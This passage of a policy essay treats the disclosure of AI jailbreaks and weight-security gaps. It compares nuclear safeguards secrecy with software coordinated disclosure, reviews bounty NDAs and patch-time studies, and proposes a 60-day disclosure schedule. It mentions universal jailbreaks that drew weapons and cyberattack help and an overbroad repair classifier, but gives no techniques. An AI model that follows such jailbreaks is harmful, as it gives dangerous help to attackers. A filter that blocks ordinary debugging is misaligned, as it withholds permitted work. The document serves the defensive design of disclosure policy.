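However, lawmakers and investors can press a company to spend more on security without anyone publishing its weaknesses. They only need to know which attackers the company claims it can stop, who checked the claim, and whether it passed. RAND's levels, the SL5 standard and the news that two companies are at about SL3 are all public, and none of them shows where a thief could start. A low grade does show attackers that an attempt is more likely to succeed. But the states that could act on this have presumably made their own assessments, while lawmakers and investors mostly haven't.

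Public grades are useful only if people can trust them. RAND apparently graded Anthropic from outside, which let the company dismiss the result. If a company grades itself, outsiders have reason to distrust the grade. An independent assessor with inside access could publish the grade and give the details only to the company and perhaps a regulator, though the assessor and the regulator could leak them too.

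Anthropic already separates public from private information to some extent. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, has a public appendix on model weight security that includes a list of notable controls. The preceding appendix is redacted.

### How the US handles nuclear security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separated public from restricted information for decades. Its rules require anyone who holds what federal law calls safeguards information to protect it, even though it isn't classified.

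Three sections of the federal regulations set out the main duties:

- 10 CFR 73.21 contains the general duty to protect safeguards information. The NRC can impose further requirements on anyone who produces, receives or acquires it, according to the eCFR, the government's online version of the regulations.
- 10 CFR 73.22 has the specific requirements for the most sensitive facilities and materials, including nuclear power plants. eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers such things as detailed security plans, the layout of alarms, and the parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses.
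- 10 CFR 73.23 sets lighter rules, known as "modified handling," for information about certain less sensitive materials, such as the radioactive sources in large industrial irradiators.

To see safeguards information, a person must normally need it for their work, pass an FBI criminal records check, and be found trustworthy and reliable in a background check (FindLaw reproduces the conditions). Some people are exempt from the checks because of their jobs. The NRC said it revised these rules in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) to prevent disclosures that might compromise the security of nuclear facilities and materials.

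The NRC discloses more about safety problems than about security problems. Plant operators have to report events such as an emergency reactor shutdown or the failure of important safety equipment, and the NRC generally publishes these reports with the name of the plant. Engineers at other plants can then check whether they have the same faulty part. For security inspections, the NRC publishes the cover letters but not the inspectors' detailed findings.

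The distinction makes sense because publicity doesn't make a pump more likely to fail, but it may attract intruders to a weak fence. Jailbreaks and weight-security gaps are like the fence. AI developers also have problems that are more like the pump, such as a classifier that someone accidentally left switched off. Once the classifier is back on, the developer can tell everyone what happened at little risk.

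### What changed after 2001

The NRC used to publish more about security. When it was developing its current reactor inspection system around 1999, people discussed whether security findings and performance indicators could help a saboteur. The agency concluded that the indicators and short descriptions it planned to publish posed no undue risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a longtime critic of the NRC.

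After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency changed its mind. In September 2004, the NRC (2004) announced that it would no longer make certain security information public or update it on its website. When the advocacy group Public Citizen asked why, the NRC (2004) answered that much of what it had routinely published "could reasonably aid those who seek to do us harm." It cited the threat environment since 2001 as background but did not cite an attack in which someone had used the information.

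The agency also wrote guidance for its staff. Under the NRC's *Withholding Criteria*, the agency would still release a plant's location, its general design and most information about risk. It would withhold detailed layouts, current vulnerabilities, and risk information that revealed a new or temporary weakness. In *Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-04-0191*, Merrifield approved the guidance as a proper balance between security and the public's need for information, and wanted all staff trained to apply it.

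Within two years, the NRC decided it had gone too far in withholding information about its security reviews. In April 2006 it approved a plan to publish more about them, and its executive director for operations said this would improve the balance, according to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (2006).

In *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11*, Lyman (2011) accepted that the NRC should protect information that terrorists could use, but argued that it had cast "an overly broad net" over information about plant security.

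A later dispute was about fire protection. In 2014, an author at the Union of Concerned Scientists learned that for nearly a decade the NRC had been withholding documents about fire protection problems and progress in fixing them. The agency would review and release such documents on request. The group's *Senseless Deprivation* objected that people can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

As in the fire protection case, a government that oversees AI companies may start by hiding details that would help an attacker and end up hiding how slowly the companies are making repairs. A developer could publish the date of its last outside security review and the number of serious findings still open, without describing any of them. Outsiders could then see delays, and theft would not become much easier.

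### Where the nuclear parallel fails

A nuclear plant's barriers are in one place, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can examine them. When the NRC keeps a weakness secret, a regulator outside the plant still knows about it and can order a repair. AI companies in the US don't seem to have an inspector with comparable access and powers, so keeping their weaknesses secret would leave the public relying on the companies' word.

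A saboteur also usually has to get near a plant, while a thief might copy model weights from another continent. AI companies change their computer systems far more often than plants rebuild their fences, so an inspection goes out of date sooner. These differences affect how to design the oversight, but they don't weaken the case for restricting the details of an unfixed gap in weight security.

The comparison mostly doesn't hold for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can test a chatbot, while the public can't test a plant's alarms. After one person finds a weakness, the next may need only a few hours to find it too. Restricting a report to people who have passed a background check gives little protection if a stranger can rediscover its contents from home.

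## What secrecy costs defenders, and the case for an end date

Someone who finds a jailbreak technique can keep it from attackers without hiding every detail from everyone forever. The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, which withholds the details from the public for a limited time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies should do the same and that most fall well short.

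Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have found universal jailbreaks and tried to report them, so they know the problem well but are not neutral. They agree with developers that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media before anyone has fixed it is dangerous. They object to keeping jailbreaks secret from governments and other developers, and to keeping them secret indefinitely.

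### What finders have to sign

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic bars participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications." A participant could therefore still be barred from discussing a jailbreak years after the company fixed it.

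The agreements also leave unclear whether researchers may warn other developers. Someone who reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI and then finds that it works on Claude doesn't seem to have clear permission to tell Anthropic. This is probably the most harmful term, because Swire's scheme calls for sharing information about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and the agreement may forbid it.

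Developers also decide how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to rate reports as less serious, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave has contacts at many of these companies and FAR.AI tests models for several of them, but FAR.AI still finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act on a finding. Anthropic's draft severity scale may make ratings more comparable, but it covers only cyberattacks.

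People outside these programs who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. Companies seem more interested in reports about copying their product than about misusing it. But the sample includes many firms that only build applications on other companies' models and couldn't fix a jailbreak themselves.

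Google sends people who want to report a jailbreak to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option has a place to describe the technique or guarantees a response.

xAI asks people to email reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Someone at xAI may have read the email and quietly repaired the gap, but a finder who hears nothing can't distinguish that from being ignored. If nobody is working on a repair, the finder's silence only postpones the day when attackers learn the technique.

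### Why developers want silence

The most obvious reason for an NDA is that publishing a jailbreak too early gives attackers a working technique, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the full details secret after the repair, since attackers can build variants from a blocked jailbreak. But neither is a reason to stop a finder from eventually saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took.

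Sometimes a developer's partners ask for secrecy. Companies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality because they were nervous about sharing sensitive findings and didn't want to attract attackers, an Anthropic spokesperson told Techzine. Anthropic loosened the agreements as the program matured. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, as long as they follow responsible disclosure standards. The findings concern software flaws and not jailbreaks, but the change suggests that a developer can relax confidentiality once the reason for it has weakened.

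Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the same concern also gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away. That is decent evidence that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any company has ignored a report because of it. Reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were overworked.

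Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has much more open terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because of pressure from the government's suspension of Fable 5, and that the severity of the risk has little to do with it. The timing supports them, but severity could still be part of the explanation, because people can patch software that a jailbroken model attacks, while a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

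Even a policy that allows publication can let the developer control the date. In its bug bounty policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. Unless such a rule includes a deadline, a slow company can delay publication indefinitely.

Strict terms may also cause leaks. Anthropic has written that a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Other finders post their jailbreaks on X because they refuse to be silenced. When OpenAI advertised a bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one who was interested in the subject thought an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from a few forum comments how many skilled people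 stay away. But an NDA binds only those who sign it, so a company that drives finders away has less control over whether they share what they know.

### Whether secrecy slows repairs

Supporters of publication expect companies to fix public flaws faster than secret ones. Arora and coauthors tested this on software flaws, using data from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a center that passes reports of flaws from the people who find them to software makers.

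*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones. They also patched flaws sooner when CERT/CC, a respected go-between, had handled them, perhaps because it had good contacts at the companies and gave them useful analysis. Such a go-between may therefore speed up repairs too, although CERT/CC may have handled the flaws that companies already cared about most.

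Suppose the same were true of jailbreaks, and that "137% more likely" means more likely on any given day. A developer that needs 14 days to repair a public jailbreak would then need about 33 days to repair a secret one. If others take 100 days on average to rediscover the jailbreak, secrecy would still be better, because attackers would have it for about 5 days by the exposure formula, instead of 14. If others take only two days, attackers would have it for 31 days, and publication would be better. So even if secrecy slows repair this much, we can't tell which is better without knowing the rediscovery rate.

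The effect may not be so large, and may even go in the other direction. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from the same research group, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, companies patched privately reported flaws sooner. According to the blog, this is because finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and companies deal with those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blog estimates that patches took 35% longer under private reporting, or 63% longer in a second version of the model. It estimates the delay at about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for serious ones.

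However, the blog's interpretation of its model seems to be wrong. This type of model estimates the rate at which companies release patches, so a positive effect means a quicker patch. In the printed results, severe flaws and open-source software both have positive effects, as expected if companies patch them sooner. Private reporting also has a positive effect on average. If the blog has described its variables correctly, companies released patches for privately reported flaws of average severity at nearly three times the rate for public ones in 2001, and at about 70% of the rate for public ones in 2003. The first version of the model also fits the data poorly. For these reasons, neither the 35% nor the 63% is reliable.

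More recent data show how companies respond to a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of software flaws from researchers, gives companies 120 days to repair each flaw. Lbath and colleagues looked at 1,417 of its advisories. For repaired flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it included only 28 repaired flaws.

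The median stayed just under the deadline for a decade, which suggests that many companies plan around it. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix outsiders' reports in 2026, so a repair doesn't always need four months. However, Google controls its own updates and has plenty of engineers. A deadline probably prevents the worst delays, but if it is long, companies may use most of it. Since a developer can often retrain a classifier in days or weeks, 120 days would be too long for a typical jailbreak.

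A deadline can also be too short. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper by Arora and two coauthors, treats the protected period before disclosure as a way to influence companies, and notes that this period affects both how good a patch is and how quickly it arrives. A rushed developer may choose a classifier that blocks far too much, as the repair of Fable 5 did when it interfered with debugging.

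A deadline only helps while the secret lasts. Lbath and colleagues write that in October 2026 three parties independently reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public. An embargo therefore needs a rule for ending early as well as a final date.

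### Whether secret stores stay secret

Whoever keeps attack techniques secret has to store them, and a large collection is worth stealing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, to itself for more than five years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals.

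A leak of repaired jailbreaks would probably do less damage, because users of a hosted model don't need to install a patch. A leak of unrepaired ones could do a great deal of damage, which is a reason to repair gaps quickly and to keep as few working techniques as possible in any one place.

Security experts worried about a failure like EternalBlue when the European Union drafted its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software. The draft required companies to tell government agencies about an unpatched flaw within 24 hours of its exploitation. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) called this counterproductive. Dozens of agencies would have had access to a running list of unpatched flaws. The 56 experts who signed the letter included a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre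 and a former president of Estonia. They feared that attackers would steal the list and that researchers would be more reluctant to work on flaws, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Faces Criticism Over Potential Misuse of Vulnerabilities*. The digital rights group EFF, which joined the letter, added that governments might use the flaws for their own attacks.

The EU kept the 24-hour deadline, and the duty to report took effect on September 11, 2026. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes how it works:

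- A company sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product.
- It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.
- The reports go to a national response team, which forwards them to the teams of other EU countries where the product is available.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives a copy at the same time. In exceptional circumstances the company can limit what ENISA sees at first.

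The European Commission has adopted separate rules on when a notification can be withheld. These rules partly address the objection, but a report about a popular product may still reach teams in many countries.

A leak would be less harmful than it sounds because of what companies have to report. *Certifying Ghosts* points out that they must report a flaw only if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. At least one attacker therefore already knows about each flaw on the list, so a leak would tell more attackers about it but wouldn't create the danger. A flaw that only an honest researcher knows about generally stays off the list. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports, including near misses, at a later stage, and those could be more valuable to a thief.

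It is too early to tell whether the experts were right. ENISA doesn't seem to have published a count of the reports, and the three-month-old store hasn't had much time to leak. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years before losing control of it.

For AI, a regulator can avoid most of this problem by not collecting techniques. California's SB 53 calls for a short description of an incident, and a regulator would need only a similar description of an unexploited jailbreak to know that a developer has a serious gap and a deadline for fixing it. If the repair needs testing, the regulator could ask an outside evaluator to do it.

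### Who learns what, and when

Barton-Cooper and Gleave first want each company to offer better terms to people who find flaws. An NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders should be free to describe their work in outline once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They should also be free to warn governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish statistics on how long repairs take. A US government order of June 2, 2026 also provides for a clearinghouse, so the idea has some official support.

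Software security offers some evidence for this. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the flaws reported by programs that selected their reports carefully, but only 5 to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programs differed in other ways, so the selection may not be the cause. But a clearinghouse that removes weak and duplicate reports should at least make strong ones harder for developers to overlook.

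A clearinghouse would hold unrepaired jailbreaks for many companies at once, which would make it a more attractive target than any single developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say little about this risk. The clearinghouse could reduce it by deleting the working prompts after the repair and keeping only the dates and grades.

Existing arrangements differ a lot in who gets the technique and whether the public ever hears about it:

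| Arrangement | Affected developer | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Gets the technique at once | Unclear whether the finder may warn them | Learns only what the developer allows |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Gets the technique at once | The finder may warn them | Learns after the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
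| CERT/CC | Gets the details at once | Those affected get them during the embargo | Gets an advisory after the fix |
| FLARE-AI | Gets the report through CERT/CC, if it takes part | Same, through CERT/CC | Same, through CERT/CC |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Shares what it knows with other members | Members can get the technique | Doesn't learn how much the members share |
| Transluce's policy | Usually hears first | May hear if their systems could have the same flaw | Usually learns within 60 days, without the most dangerous details |
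| Embedded evaluators | Learns during the evaluation | Depends on the agreement | Gets a report that the developer can partly redact |

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so it doesn't require a new institution, but it relies on developers choosing to take part.

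The most detailed policy on an end date comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks much like software vulnerabilities. Transluce normally tells the developer first and the public no more than 60 days later. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. It may skip the advance notice for developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them legal protection.

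The 60-day deadline limits how long Transluce stays silent about a gap, but it doesn't require Transluce to publish everything. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as how to get instructions for a biological weapon, especially if nobody can patch the model. It may also hold back some of its attack prompts so that it can check later whether a developer repaired the weakness or only blocked the published examples. This seems a better policy for jailbreaks than the full publication that often follows a software patch, because the public still learns about the gap on time and attackers find it harder to build variants of the attack.

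Transluce makes one more exception, for binding agreements with developers that give it special access. This exception could become important because in November 2026 OpenAI named Transluce as one of four organizations that will assess its systems from inside. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic has given METR staff similar access and can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto their reports. An evaluator with inside access can find gaps that outsiders would miss, which may be worth some redaction. But readers can't judge whether a redaction protects the public or the company unless someone else has seen the missing text. The developer could help by giving a reason for each redaction and a date for reconsidering it.

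### One report, sorted by audience

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a tester who hasn't signed an NDA finds a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from company A's hosted model. Two days later the tester confirms that it also works on company B's. A schedule with a 60-day limit might look like this:

| Date | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Company A | The full technique, examples, the model version and how long the search took |
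| March 3 | Company B | The full technique and examples from its own model |
| March 3 | The regulator | That a universal cyber jailbreak affects both companies, how severe it is, whether anyone is known to have used it, and the deadline |
| March 15 | The regulator | That A has added a new classifier, and whether the tester's variants still get through |
| April 16 | The regulator | That B hasn't repaired the gap and has two weeks left |
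| April 30 | The public | Which models had the gap, how severe it was, when each company heard about it and repaired it, and whether their records show earlier use |
| August 31 | The public, if it is safe by then | A general explanation of the weakness, without working prompts |

The tester repeats the test in March because a company can wrongly believe it has closed a gap. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw, and jailbreaks are probably harder to fix than most software flaws.

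The companies shouldn't treat April 30 as a target. If others need 100 days on average to rediscover the technique, the chance that a hostile party has it rises from about 13% by March 15 to 45% by April 30. The regulator therefore hears about B's delay two weeks before the public does. In the meantime, officials can press B to restrict the dangerous ability without knowing the technique.

If B still hasn't repaired the gap on April 30, announcing that its model is open to a universal jailbreak would invite attackers to look for it, but saying nothing would reward B for being slow and leave its customers uninformed. The tester could give B one two-week extension if B can show that a repair is nearly ready, and otherwise publish on time without describing the technique.

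New information should change the dates. If a second honest finder reports the same jailbreak on March 8, both companies should assume that attackers have it too and restrict the ability immediately, even if the classifier isn't ready. If either company finds that someone has already used the jailbreak in an attack, it should tell the regulator within a day and warn the likely victims without waiting until April 30.

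For a biology jailbreak, the tester could keep the same dates but leave out the August explanation, unless outside experts agree that publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. If the jailbreak also worked on an open-weight model, the tester could send the technique to companies that host the model for others.
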